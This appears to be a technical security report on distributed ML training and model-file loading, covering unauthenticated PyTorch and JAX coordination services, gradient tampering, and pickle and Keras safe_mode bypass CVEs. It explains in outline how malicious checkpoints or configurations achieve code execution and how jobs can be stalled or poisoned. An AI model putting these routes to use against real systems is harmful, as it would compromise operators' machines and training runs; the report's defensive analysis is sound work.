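1. The user or a launcher program gives every worker the address of the machine that runs worker 0, a free port on that machine, the number of workers and the worker's own rank.
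2. Worker 0 starts a TCPStore on that port. This is a small server that holds a table of keys (names) and values.
3. The other 31 workers connect to the store. Start-up waits until all of them have joined.
4. The workers use the store to exchange the addresses they need for direct connections.
5. They connect to one another through a communication library and start training.

PyTorch normally uses Nvidia's NCCL library for Nvidia GPUs and the Gloo library for CPUs. It can also use MPI (Message Passing Interface), a long-established standard for scientific clusters, but only if the user builds PyTorch from source on a machine that has MPI. By default, Gloo connects every worker to every other, which makes 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 connections in this 32-worker job.

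In JAX, process 0 runs a coordination service instead of a TCPStore. According to JAX's documentation, the processes use it to discover each other and share details of their hardware. It also checks that they are all still running and helps save checkpoints. Arrays travel between machines over special links such as Nvidia's NVLink where available, and otherwise over Ethernet or InfiniBand.

A server often has several network interfaces, for example one on a private cluster network and one on the internet. The interfaces a program listens on determine who can connect to it.

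| Part of the job | What listens | On which interfaces | Identity check | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's TCPStore | one process, on port 29500 by default | all | none | none |
| JAX's coordination service | process 0, on a port the user chooses | all, unless the user names one | no documented setting | no documented setting |
| Gloo connections | every worker | one that Gloo picks or the user names | only in an optional mode | only in an optional mode |
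| NCCL connections | every worker | one that NCCL picks or the user names | none | none |
| MPI connections | depends on the MPI installation | depends on the installation | depends on the installation | depends on the installation |

### What a stranger on the network could do

An RPC worker runs whatever function the caller names, while a TCPStore only stores bytes and returns them. PyTorch's *TCPStore.hpp* defines commands to read, write and delete keys, and none of them takes a password. The values are mostly addresses and counters, so a stranger who reads them learns little beyond the layout of the cluster. A stranger could do more harm by changing them, for example by replacing a worker's address so that the other workers try to connect to the wrong machine.

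Stalling a job is probably the easiest attack, because the workers have to wait for each other. By default, a stalled NCCL operation times out after 10 minutes, and the process crashes. On 1,000 GPUs, those 10 minutes waste about 167 GPU-hours, and the job also loses its work since the last checkpoint. In JAX, each process regularly sends a heartbeat message to a coordination service to confirm that it is running. If the service receives no heartbeat from a process for 100 seconds, it marks that process as dead, and all the others shut down. An attacker who can block one worker's heartbeats can therefore stop the whole job.

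A stranger might also join the job. PyTorch has a launcher for elastic jobs, which machines can join or leave during the run. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.elastic.rendezvous.dynamic_rendezvous*, each machine adds itself to a shared list under its network name and two identifying numbers, none of which proves that it belongs there. If a job accepts between four and eight machines, the launcher waits another 30 seconds after the fourth one joins, and a stranger's machine that joined in that time would count as the fifth. If it also ran a matching training script, it would receive the model's parameters when the workers synchronise their copies, and its gradients would go into the averages. PyTorch's developers warn that people can sometimes recover training data from a model's weights, so the parameters themselves can be sensitive.

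An attacker who controls a switch or machine on the route between workers can read or change unencrypted gradients without joining the training job. Suppose each of the 32 workers computes a gradient of 0.02 for some parameter, and the attacker changes one of these values to 64. The average becomes (31 × 0.02 + 64) / 32 ≈ 2.02, about 100 times too large. Comparing the workers' copies of the model wouldn't reveal the change, because they would all still match. Many training scripts cap the size of gradients, which would limit the damage. Someone on the office Ethernet may be able to connect to the store but can't see gradients that travel over NVLink or a separate InfiniBand network.

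These servers and libraries are native code that reads lengths and other fields from network messages, so a missing check on those fields could corrupt memory, as in llama.cpp's RPC server.

All of these consequences are inferences from the design, not demonstrated attacks. *Reporting a security vulnerability*, from the developers of the older framework Apache MXNet, lists similar threats to distributed training: plain-text traffic, the lack of any login for the machines in a job, and denial of service by someone on the same network. The evidence for code execution, which involves pickle, is firmer.

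### Stores and messages that contain pickled objects

The best-documented case is CVE-2025-47277 in vLLM, which uses PyTorch's distributed layer for multi-machine runs. In one optional set-up, one machine sends its KV cache (the intermediate results from processing a prompt) to another. The tensors go from GPU to GPU through NCCL. According to OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025), vLLM sent the control messages separately, as pickled Python objects, and opened a TCPStore to connect the machines.

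The operator enters an address for this traffic, and vLLM's developers intended the service to be reachable only on a private network. But TCPStore used the address only to tell clients where to connect, and its server listened on every interface. On a machine with a private address, 10.0.0.5, and a public one, entering 10.0.0.5 would have opened the port on both. The receiving process unpickled whatever arrived, so anyone who connected could run code on the server. The people who reported the flaw demonstrated this with a working attack.

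The flaw scores 9.8 but affects only vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and only installations that use this transfer feature with one of vLLM's two engines. Three parties reported it independently, including a researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. PyTorch's developers received a private report about the listening behaviour and decided that it was intentional, so vLLM's developers worked around it in version 0.8.5 by making the store listen only on the interface that the operator chose.

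GitHub classed the flaw as deserialization of untrusted data, according to NIST's National Vulnerability Database. The fix limits who can connect, but the advisory mentions no change to the unpickling, so an attacker who gets onto the private network may still be able to run code. vLLM's *Security* guide describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. It also warns that PyTorch's distributed layer may open services on all network interfaces.

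Horovod, a data-parallel training library that works with several frameworks, had a more direct version of the fault. Its elastic mode has a rendezvous server that accepts values over HTTP. OSV's *CVE-2024-10190* (2025) explains that the server itself unpickled each value it received, so anyone who could reach it could run code there without an account. The flaw affects versions through 0.28.1 and also scores 9.8. In June 2026 it received another public record, OSV's *Horovod Vulnerable to Command Injection* (2026), whose description still names no fixed version.

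The Horovod entry appeared on March 20, 2025, the same day as CVE-2024-7804, the report about unpickling in PyTorch RPC that Huntr rejected twelve days later. Both describe a server that unpickles data from an unknown caller. The case for calling this a vulnerability is stronger for Horovod, because a rendezvous server only has to exchange names, numbers and addresses, while an RPC layer has to accept functions.

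PyTorch's elastic launcher has a similar pattern in a copy of its source code from April 2025. It keeps the job's shared state as a pickle in the store, and each machine unpickles it whenever it synchronises. An attacker who could replace that value could run code on every machine in the job. This risk is inferred from the source code, and the advisories for vLLM and Horovod do not demonstrate it. The launcher catches the error from a corrupt pickle, but a malicious pickle can run code before any error occurs.

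The launcher's requests to the store also include a token. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.elastic.rendezvous.c10d_rendezvous_backend* shows that this token is a copy of the current state. It stops a machine with old information from overwriting newer information, but it doesn't work as a credential because anyone who can read the state has the token too.

The shared state consists of a round number, two Boolean flags, a deadline, lists of machines and the times of their last heartbeats. A plain data format such as JSON could hold all of this without allowing function calls. Switching to one would remove the route to code execution with almost no loss of speed, but an attacker could still stall the job.

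In some frameworks the pickled objects do need to contain code. MXNet users can write their own optimizer, which a worker pickles and sends to the servers, and the servers run it without checking it. XGBoost, a library for training decision-tree models, has a helper function that uses pickle to send a Python object from one worker to the others. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* explains that training doesn't use the helper, which is for people who write custom metrics. Its developers leave it to users to ensure that nobody else can tamper with the traffic. In these cases a different data format isn't enough, and the receiver needs to know who sent the object.

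### What authentication and encryption would cost

PyTorch's developers argue against authentication and encryption on performance grounds but publish no supporting figures. A rough calculation shows that the two differ widely in performance overhead.

If a login took a millisecond of processor time on each side of a new connection, the machine with the store would spend about a second checking the other 1,023 workers in a 1,024-worker job. If Gloo then connected every pair of workers, there would be 523,776 connections, but each worker would handle only 1,023 of them, which would take about another second. Start-up time matters at this scale, and PyTorch's developers replaced the TCPStore server partly to improve it in jobs with more than 1,024 workers. But an extra second or two is negligible in a run that lasts days.

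Encrypting the store's traffic would also take little processor time. If each of the 1,024 workers exchanged 100 kilobytes with the store, the total would be about 100 megabytes, which a processor core that encrypts 5 gigabytes a second could handle in about 20 milliseconds.

Encrypting gradients takes much more computation. A model with 7 billion parameters and four-byte gradients produces 28 GB of gradients per worker at each step. In a common form of all-reduce, each worker sends almost twice that amount, about 56 GB, because it sends data once to add up the gradients and again to pass on the results. A 400-gigabit network card can send this in 1.1 seconds. At 5 GB a second per core, a machine would need ten cores to encrypt outgoing data as fast as the card can send it, and ten more to decrypt incoming data. A machine with eight GPUs and eight such cards would need 160 cores for encryption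 and decryption alone.

NCCL also supports GPUDirect, which lets a network card read GPU memory without passing the data through the CPU. Encrypting gradients on the CPU would give up that direct path, so performance is a strong reason not to do it but a weak reason to leave the store open to anyone.

### Protections that already exist

Gloo workers can already use TLS to verify each other and encrypt everything they send. In PyTorch 2.6.0, *GlooDeviceFactory.cpp* uses plain TCP by default on Linux, but an environment variable turns on TLS. Other variables supply a private key, a certificate and the certificates of the authorities to trust. TLS is available only in PyTorch builds that include it.

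TLS in Gloo leaves much of a typical job unprotected. Training on Nvidia GPUs normally uses NCCL instead, and PyTorch's manual describes Gloo as slower for GPUs. TLS in Gloo also doesn't cover the TCPStore or the pickled state of an elastic job. A stranger who changed an address in the store couldn't pose as a worker without a valid certificate, but could still stall the job.

PyTorch's workers can also find each other without a network store, through a file on a shared disk. The operating system's file permissions then control who can read or change the file. The disk has to support file locking, and each run needs a new file because a file left over from an earlier run can cause a deadlock. The later connections between workers are still unprotected.

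JAX users can restrict the coordination service to one interface with the `coordinator_bind_address` setting. JAX's developers warn that on machines with several interfaces, a single interface may not be enough for all the workers to connect. The service uses gRPC, which supports TLS and can require a certificate from each client, but JAX's manual lists no parameter for either in the start-up function.

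Nvidia added encryption of this kind to Dynamo, its system for serving models on many machines. Nvidia's *TLS* page describes encryption for requests to Dynamo's workers and for their responses. As with Gloo, the traffic is plain text unless the operator configures encryption. Requests and responses are much smaller than gradients, so Dynamo provides little evidence about the overhead of encrypting a training run.

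Operators can also encrypt the network beneath the framework with tools such as WireGuard or IPsec, which protect all ordinary IP traffic between two machines. This requires no change to PyTorch or JAX and covers the store as well as the gradients. However, it adds the same overhead per byte as other software encryption, and it usually doesn't cover data that NCCL sends directly over InfiniBand. It also identifies only machines, so it doesn't separate users who share a cluster.

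## PyTorch checkpoints and the failures of weights-only loading

PyTorch loads checkpoints with pickle, whose loader also let attackers run code through vLLM's and Horovod's network ports. A firewall doesn't stop a malicious checkpoint, because users download the file themselves, often from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. PyTorch's developers therefore added a safe-loading mode, `weights_only`, which has been the default since version 2.6. Researchers have found two ways to bypass it, and a third flaw is in a PyTorch file format that seems to load without using this mode.

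### A checkpoint as a small program

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a simple computer called a stack machine. The loader carries out the instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values that it adds to and removes from at the top.

Suppose a checkpoint contains one 2 by 2 weight matrix of 32-bit floats. The matrix's 16 bytes of numbers are in a separate file from the instructions in `data.pkl`. The loader first puts an empty dictionary and the name "weight" on the stack, then does roughly the following.

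| Instruction | What the loader does | Top of the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` | finds the function `_rebuild_tensor_v2` by its module and name | the function |
| several that add plain values | adds a description of the storage: 32-bit floats, file 0, four elements | the description |
| `BINPERSID` | swaps the description for the block of numbers | the block |
| several that add plain values | adds the offset 0, the shape (2, 2), the strides (2, 1) and two settings | the last setting |
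| `TUPLE` | packs the block and these values together as arguments | the arguments |
| `REDUCE` | calls the function with the arguments | the finished tensor |
| `SETITEM` | stores the tensor in the dictionary under "weight" | the dictionary |

Python's ordinary pickle loader is dangerous because the `GLOBAL` instruction imports any module the file names, and `REDUCE` calls any function with any arguments the file supplies. Normal checkpoints use these instructions to rebuild tensors, but a malicious checkpoint can use them to run system commands and still be a valid pickle. The commands run during loading, before the user has a model to inspect, and the remaining instructions can still produce working weights.

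In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cites a case in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, attacked training on a large cluster partly by putting code into model checkpoints. A rule against downloading files from strangers would not have stopped the intern, who was an insider.

### The restricted unpickler

PyTorch introduced its safe mode, weights-only loading, in October 2022, after complaints in February 2021, according to slides from the security conference Black Hat (2024). *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* introduced the mode, which permitted simple values such as numbers and strings, a few containers, and PyTorch's own tensor types. It was off by default.

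The mode replaces Python's loader with a separate one that carries out the same kind of instructions under tighter rules. In version 2.6.0, the code in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* handles 34 instructions and raises an error on any other. It also changes what the risky ones do:

- `GLOBAL` never imports anything. It looks the name up in a fixed table and raises an error if the name isn't there.
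- `REDUCE` checks again that the function is in the table before calling it.
- `BINPERSID` fetches blocks of numbers and nothing else.
- `APPEND`, which adds an item to a list, works only on a real Python list.

The table has number types, tensor and storage classes, containers such as sets, and a dozen functions like `_rebuild_tensor_v2` that rebuild particular kinds of tensor.

Filters like this are easy to get slightly wrong. The developers meant one test in the same file to reject any storage description that is neither a tuple (a fixed group of values) nor an integer. Because of a double negative, the test rejects integers and lets strings through. The mistake seems harmless, because the function that receives the description accepts only tuples.

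Many checkpoints contain more than plain tensors, such as NumPy arrays or a project's own tensor classes. To load them, users can add functions and classes to the allowlist with `add_safe_globals`, or temporarily with `safe_globals`. PyTorch refuses additions from four operating-system and interpreter modules (`sys`, `os`, `posix` and `nt`), but this blocklist doesn't include the module that contains `eval`. Once a function is on the allowlist, a file can call it with any arguments. The user therefore has to judge whether the function is safe with hostile arguments, which is harder than judging whether its author had good intentions.

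The error message for a rejected file suggests either adding the missing name to the table or loading the file again with `weights_only=False`. PyTorch warns that the second option "can result in arbitrary code execution" but adds that it will "likely succeed", so a user in a hurry can easily bypass the restriction.

According to mikaylagawarecki, PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that `torch.load` would default to weights-only loading, and made the change in 2.6. Checkpoints that contain an entire model object, not just its parameters, stopped loading by default. PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False` for such old files. The new default doesn't apply when a program supplies its own pickle module. Operators who can't edit a program can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to turn on weights-only loading for every `torch.load` call, even where the programmer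 turned it off.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions and have no field that specifies a function to call. A file begins with the length of its header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions in the raw bytes that follow. For the 2 by 2 matrix, the header would give 32-bit floats, the shape 2 by 2, and positions 0 and 16. The loader can check that these positions match the expected size of 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes and that the file has 16 bytes there.

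A safetensors file can't contain arbitrary Python objects, which training checkpoints often include along with the parameters. PyTorch's developers wrote in the security policy for version 2.6.0 that safetensors "gives the most safety" but is the most limited in what it supports. They described `weights_only=True` as "secure to our knowledge", though with a "significantly larger surface of attack" (PyTorch). Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to slides from Canonical, which develops Ubuntu Linux.

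### Three broken assumptions

The three flaws failed at different places, so fixing one did nothing for the others.

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | every file that `torch.load` opens goes through the restricted unpickler | 2.6.0 refuses the formats that didn't |
| CVE-2026-24747 | permitted instructions are harmless, and a file's declared sizes are true | fixed in 2.10.0 |
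| CVE-2026-4538 | files in PyTorch's newer export format come from a trusted source | no fixed version in the CVE description |

### CVE-2025-32434: files that went around the filter

`torch.load` accepts several formats, including TorchScript, which stores a model's program with its parameters so that the model can run without Python. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TCHST-301* shows the layout of a TorchScript archive, which has a folder of source code next to the pickled data.

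Zhou and Song (2025), two security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, describe in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* how they found the flaw. They noticed that `torch.load` still supported TorchScript with `weights_only=True`, then found several vulnerabilities in the TorchScript engine and eventually ran their own code. The attack would work even if the restricted unpickler were perfect, because another part of PyTorch was handling the file.

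Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a bug report for the Fedora Linux distribution, gives a second account of the cause. Alexander Lent commented there that the problem was an old checkpoint format based on tar archives, which PyTorch could only load unsafely, and linked to the change that made `torch.load` reject that format.

The source code of version 2.6.0 supports both accounts. With `weights_only` on, PyTorch raises separate errors for TorchScript archives and old tar files. Without that error, the tar loader would also have used the restricted unpickler, so the danger was probably in its other steps, which unpack files from the archive onto the disk and read each tensor's shape, strides and offset directly from the file.

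According to OSV's *PyTorch*, a copy of the advisory, the person who reported the flaw argued that people had chosen `weights_only=True` precisely because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. This probably explains why the developers accepted the report even though their policy excludes untrusted models. Loading an unknown model with the mode off carries the risk the policy warns about, but the developers had specifically promised that the mode was safe, and the flaw broke that promise.

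Version 2.6.0 was already out when the CVE entry appeared in April 2025, but many systems were slow to get the fix. On December 25, eight months after Red Hat opened the Fedora report, Lent was still proposing a repair for Fedora 42 in his comments on it. Debian lists PyTorch 1.13.1, the version in its "bookworm" release, as vulnerable.

### CVE-2026-24747: a fault inside the filter

Nine months later, PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in the restricted unpickler itself. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) credits Ji'an Zhou, one of the two engineers who found the TorchScript route, and describes two faults.

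The first flaw concerns `SETITEM`, the instruction that stores the weight matrix in a dictionary. In version 2.6.0, `APPEND` checks that it has a list, but `SETITEM` doesn't check that it has a dictionary. It runs Python's `object[key] = value` on whatever object is there. This adds an entry to a dictionary, but if the object is a tensor, it writes numbers into the tensor's memory. OSV lists heap corruption as the result. The comment at the top of the 2.6.0 source file mentions the restriction on `APPEND` but not one for `SETITEM`, so the developers probably never considered the case.

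The other fault is a mismatch between the size that a checkpoint declares and the data it contains. Cherny (2026), a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, explains how it works in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*. The pickle data declares a large tensor, but the file that holds the tensor's numbers is tiny. PyTorch loads the file into a small block of memory, then creates a tensor of the declared size on top of it.

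For example, a checkpoint might declare a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of 32-bit floats, or 4,000,000 bytes, while the file contains only 64 bytes of data for it. Row 500, column 0 is a valid position in that matrix, 2,000,000 bytes from the start. Reading it goes almost 2 MB past the end of the 64-byte block.

A list of permitted functions cannot catch a checkpoint that records a false storage length, because the file names only `_rebuild_tensor_v2` and an ordinary storage type, as legitimate checkpoints do. The usual protection against bad views, comparing a tensor's shape with the recorded length of its storage, also fails because that length is false. Comparing the recorded length with the number of bytes in the archive catches the error. Ollama's server lacked this check when it converted uploaded models.

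The two faults could also reinforce each other. PyTorch normally rejects an index outside a tensor's shape, so assigning to a tensor should be safe. But if the shape is much larger than the memory behind it, an index can pass this check and still write to memory that holds other data.

In version 2.6.0, PyTorch's loader for its older checkpoint format allocates as much memory as the file declares, then copies the numbers in (PyTorch). At that step, a false size wastes memory instead of producing a tensor larger than its block. An attacker could still exhaust a machine's memory this way, and PyTorch's developers don't promise to prevent that.

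Cherny reported the size mismatch to PyTorch on December 23, 2025. By her account, PyTorch's developers closed the report as out of scope on January 29, 2026, two days after publishing an advisory that lists what looks like the same fault. They may have treated her report as a duplicate, or the fault as a documented limit of the mode. Either way, the closure left it unclear whether they consider memory corruption under `weights_only` a vulnerability.

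On October 27, 2025, mikaylagawarecki added a list of the limits of weights-only loading to PyTorch's development documentation (PyTorch), but the documentation shipped with version 2.9.1 still lacked it (PyTorch). According to the current text, the mode narrows the opportunities for remote code execution but doesn't guard against denial of service, and memory corruption "might still be possible" (PyTorch).

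A scanner that relies only on OSV's entry for this flaw also won't warn someone who installed PyTorch in the normal way. The entry lists the affected package on PyPI, the Python package index, as `pytorch`, versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2, but PyTorch's real package there is `torch`. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* is more useful because it lists the "trixie" release, which has PyTorch 2.6.0, as vulnerable. People who upgraded to 2.6.0 to remove the TorchScript route therefore still had the faulty unpickler, now switched on by default.

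### Valid tensors that later code misuses

Even with both faults repaired, an unpickler returns numbers that the attacker chose. PyTorch gives the example of a program that loads two ordinary tensors, one of indices and one of values, and combines them into a sparse tensor. An index that is too large can then cause the kind of out-of-bounds access that affected vLLM. In 2.6.0, the older loader validates sparse tensors stored in the file, but it can't check those that a program builds later.

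*AI Security at Scale*, a 2026 conference talk by Keys, describes a memory fault in GPTQModel, a tool for compressing language models. Values from a checkpoint caused the GPU kernel that decompresses the weights to read outside its memory. A safetensors file can contain the same bad values, so the kernel has to check its own indices whatever the file format.

### CVE-2026-4538: a format outside the filter

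PyTorch's `torch.export` saves a model's graph of operations and its weights in a `.pt2` archive. OSV's *PyTorch pt2 Loading deserialization* (2026) reports that PyTorch 2.10.0, the release that repaired the restricted unpickler, deserializes data unsafely when it loads these archives.

The official description refers only to "an unknown function" of the loader. *PyTorch PT2 Archive RCE via weights_only=False (Post-fix Bypass)*, an anonymous report in a Hugging Face repository, says that the code that loads the archive's weights calls `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`, and still did so in version 2.12.0. Nobody else appears to have confirmed this, and the report's account of earlier CVEs looks wrong, but its explanation fits the official description.

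If this account is right, PyTorch's own code bypassed the restricted unpickler by calling `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`, so the unpickler itself wasn't at fault. The change of default in 2.6 couldn't help, because a default applies only when the caller omits the setting. The environment variable that forces weights-only loading should work as a stopgap, because it overrides an explicit `False`, though some legitimate archives might then fail to load.

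The reporter told PyTorch's developers about the flaw through a pull request, but according to the CVE description they had "not reacted yet". The description lists no fixed version, and OSV last changed its copy in July 2026. Debian still lists the flaw as open in PyTorch.

The lower of this flaw's two scores, 5.3, makes it look much less serious than CVE-2026-24747, which scored 8.8, although both involve someone opening a malicious file. For CVE-2026-24747, the scorers assumed a remote attacker who persuades a user to load the file, and they rated the harm as high. Exploit Intel's *PyTorch pt2 Loading deserialization* shows that the 5.3 is based on low harm and an attacker with an account on the same machine. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4538* likewise lists disclosure of information, changes to data and denial of service, but not code execution. If the loader does use ordinary pickle, the low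 harm rating is wrong, because a file could then run any code.

### Evidence of attacks

None of the three flaws has a confirmed attack on a real victim in these records.

- For CVE-2025-32434, OpenCVE showed a severity of 9.3 but only a 1.2% estimated chance of exploitation in May 2026. The flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.
- For CVE-2026-24747, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation three days after the flaw became public, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026).
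- For CVE-2026-4538, CISA recorded a proof of concept, meaning a published demonstration. Exploit Intel gives the estimated chance of exploitation as 0.02%.

These are weak reassurances, because CISA assessed CVE-2026-24747 very early and a company that loses data through a model file may never identify the file.

The Comparitech newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* describes a talk at Black Hat Asia in 2026 in which researchers went from a malicious PyTorch file to code execution in three stages. TorchScript files triggered a memory fault even with `weights_only=True`, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on a live installation of OpenSearch, a search engine. The newsletter doesn't identify the PyTorch version or the faulty code. `torch.load` has rejected TorchScript archives since 2.6.0, so the installation may have used an older version, or the researchers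 may have found another way to reach the fault.

Attackers do not need a flaw in the restricted unpickler if a program still loads checkpoints with ordinary pickle, as some do. For example, Hugging Face's library of image models could run code from a malicious checkpoint until version 1.0.26, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026). Rapid7, a security company, analysed model files that abused pickle's normal behaviour to install VShell, a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. Its developer built VShell for authorised security tests, but suspected Chinese state-sponsored groups have also used it.

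The lack of known attacks on `weights_only` may mean only that attackers haven't needed one, and that could change as more programs adopt the mode.

### Why scanning files is a poor substitute

Some users rely on scanners to find malicious checkpoints before loading them. Picklescan, an open-source tool by Matthieu Maitre, reads the instructions in a pickle file without executing them and looks for suspicious imports. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported three critical flaws that let a malicious PyTorch model get past Picklescan and run code when the user loaded the file.

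Developers can fix those flaws, but the approach has deeper problems. A scanner of this kind must recognise every dangerous function, and Python has a great many modules, including any that the user has installed. If the scanner misses a dangerous function, a file that uses it can pass. The restricted unpickler allows only the functions on its list, so leaving one off causes an error, which is annoying but safe.

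A scanner also has to read a file exactly as `torch.load` does. Checkpoints are ZIP archives, which normally contain checksums, but PyTorch lets users save a checkpoint without computing them. According to PyTorch's documentation, other tools may then fail to unzip the file, although `torch.load` still opens it. If a scanner gives up on such an archive and reports no problems, the user gets a clean result for an unexamined file.

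PyTorch has a function that reads a checkpoint's instructions without running them and lists the names missing from the permitted table. The list can be incomplete because, as the documentation warns, some types are created only while the file loads. With older versions of NumPy, a user can approve every name on the list and still get an error about a type that wasn't on it.

A scanner that looks at imports cannot detect the size mismatch in CVE-2026-24747, because every name in the file is legitimate. To detect it, the scanner would have to compare the declared and actual sizes, as PyTorch's loader should.

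## Keras safe mode and model configurations that name code

Like a pickle file, a model file for the model-building library Keras can choose which functions a loader calls. Keras describes a model in JSON, which can't contain function calls, but its loader looks up the Python classes and functions named in the JSON and calls them with arguments from the same file. Researchers have repeatedly bypassed Keras's safe-loading mode, `safe_mode`, since early 2025. Some libraries for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) have had the same kind of flaw.

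### From a configuration to a running model

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive. According to Kovelamudi and Chollet's *Save, serialize, and export models*, it contains a configuration file named `config.json`, a weights file, and a metadata file with details such as the Keras version. The configuration has an entry for every layer and for smaller objects inside the layers, such as an L1 regularizer, which penalizes large weights during training.

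| Field | Value in the example | What the loader does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `module` | `keras.regularizers` | imports this module |
| `class_name` | `L1` | finds this class in the module |
| `config` | a strength of 0.005 | passes it to the class as an argument |
| `registered_name` | empty | for custom objects, finds the class that the user registered |

The loader then calls the class's `from_config` method, which normally passes the settings to the constructor. Entries can contain other entries, so the loader repeats these steps until it has rebuilt the whole model.

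A pickle loader does much the same with its `GLOBAL` and `REDUCE` instructions. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, argue that such JSON formats therefore need as much caution as formats that store code. Safety depends on how strictly the loader checks a name before acting on it.

Keras doesn't store a custom layer's Python code in the model file. The user must already have the code and either register the class with Keras or pass it to the loader. A stranger's file therefore seems limited to code already on the machine, but that code includes Python's standard library, which has functions that start other programs.

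### What safe mode refuses

Some Keras files contain code because of Lambda layers. A Lambda layer wraps a short Python function, such as one that divides every pixel value by 255, so the developer doesn't have to define a class for it. Keras stores the function in the configuration as text-encoded bytecode, the compiled form that Python's interpreter runs. An attacker can put any function there.

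Safe mode, introduced in Keras 2.13 and on by default, is a defence against this. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) reproduces the check, which is narrow. The loader raises an error if an entry's class name is the special marker for embedded bytecode. The error message suggests passing `safe_mode=False` or calling `enable_unsafe_deserialization`, which turns the protection off for the whole program.

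An entry that refers to an existing function by name contains no bytecode, so this check doesn't stop it.

### The flaws of 2024 and 2025

| Flaw | What the loader accepted | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3660 | embedded code in Lambda layers | before 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CVE-2025-1550 | functions from any Python module | 3.0.0 to 3.8.0 | 3.9.0 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | a file-downloading function inside Keras | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 | 3.11.0 |
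| CVE-2025-9906 | the Keras function that turns safe mode off | before 3.11.0 | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | embedded code in older `.h5` files | 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2025-49655 | a pickle inside a layer's settings | 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 | 3.11.3 |

CVE-2024-3660 concerns Keras versions that predate safe mode. CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) reports that these versions load Lambda layers without any check. Google replied that this was not a vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation covered the risk sufficiently. The centre published the CVE anyway, to give users a reason to upgrade to version 2.13, which was already out.

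The centre also doubted that every newcomer understood TensorFlow's principle that models are programs. A newcomer might expect a trusted library to run only its own code. Safe mode was meant to meet this expectation by refusing to run code from the model file. The next flaws instead relied on code that was already installed.

**CVE-2025-1550.** Digregorio and colleagues found that the loader made no further checks if an entry named a function instead of a class. Any function that Python could import, including one that starts other programs, could take the place of a layer. Keras connects a model's layers by calling each one on its inputs, so the function ran during loading.

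JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) describes a related route, in which a Lambda entry names an existing function instead of containing bytecode. Keras always passes a tensor as the first argument and requires the others to be passed by name, which limits the functions an attacker can use. JFrog's researchers still found a standard-library function that fit these limits and could run commands.

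Keras 3.9, released on March 4, 2025, fetches functions by module name only from Keras and three related packages. *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists only versions before 3.8.0 as affected. JFrog and Digregorio et al. both place the fix in 3.9, so a company that followed INCIBE's entry could have kept the vulnerable 3.8.0.

**CVE-2025-8747.** JFrog pointed out a gap in this repair eight days after the release. A model configuration could call Keras's own `get_file` function, which downloads a file from a given address to a given folder, and overwrite files on the victim's machine. An attacker who replaced the list of keys authorized for remote login could then log in. Safe mode did not block the call because the model file contained no Python code of its own. The public advisory appeared on August 12, five months after JFrog's article.

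**CVE-2025-9906.** A design mistake let a model file turn off safe mode while Keras was loading it. The function that turns safe mode off, which the error message recommends, was also in an approved package. Tenable's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) explains that a configuration could call this function and then load a Lambda layer containing bytecode. Setting `safe_mode=True` explicitly didn't prevent this. Corgea's *Keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists all versions before 3.11.0 as affected.

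The developers closed both routes in 3.11.0. They required every object the loader fetches by name to be of a type that Keras itself saves, such as a layer, and blocked several helper functions by name.

**CVE-2025-9905.** Keras still loads its older `.h5` files, which can also contain Lambda layers with code. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) reports that when a user opened one with `safe_mode=True`, the main loading function passed the file to an older loader without the setting, and Keras gave no warning. Because the attacker chooses the file format, the checks on `.keras` files did not protect a user who would open either kind.

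Keras's documentation mentioned that the setting applied only to the newer format, and the CERT Coordination Center had made the same point 17 months earlier. The reporter asked several colleagues, all security researchers, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting silently, even after reading the documentation.

Google's security team first marked the report as infeasible to fix and told Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The team conceded that the name might be poor and said it didn't speak for Keras's developers, who accepted the report and extended safe mode to `.h5` files in Keras 3.11.3.

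A survey by Digregorio and colleagues supports the remark about the name. They showed 53 people who had loaded or shared models two Keras snippets that differed only in this setting. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small, but the change is large, and Google's own security team doesn't trust the setting.

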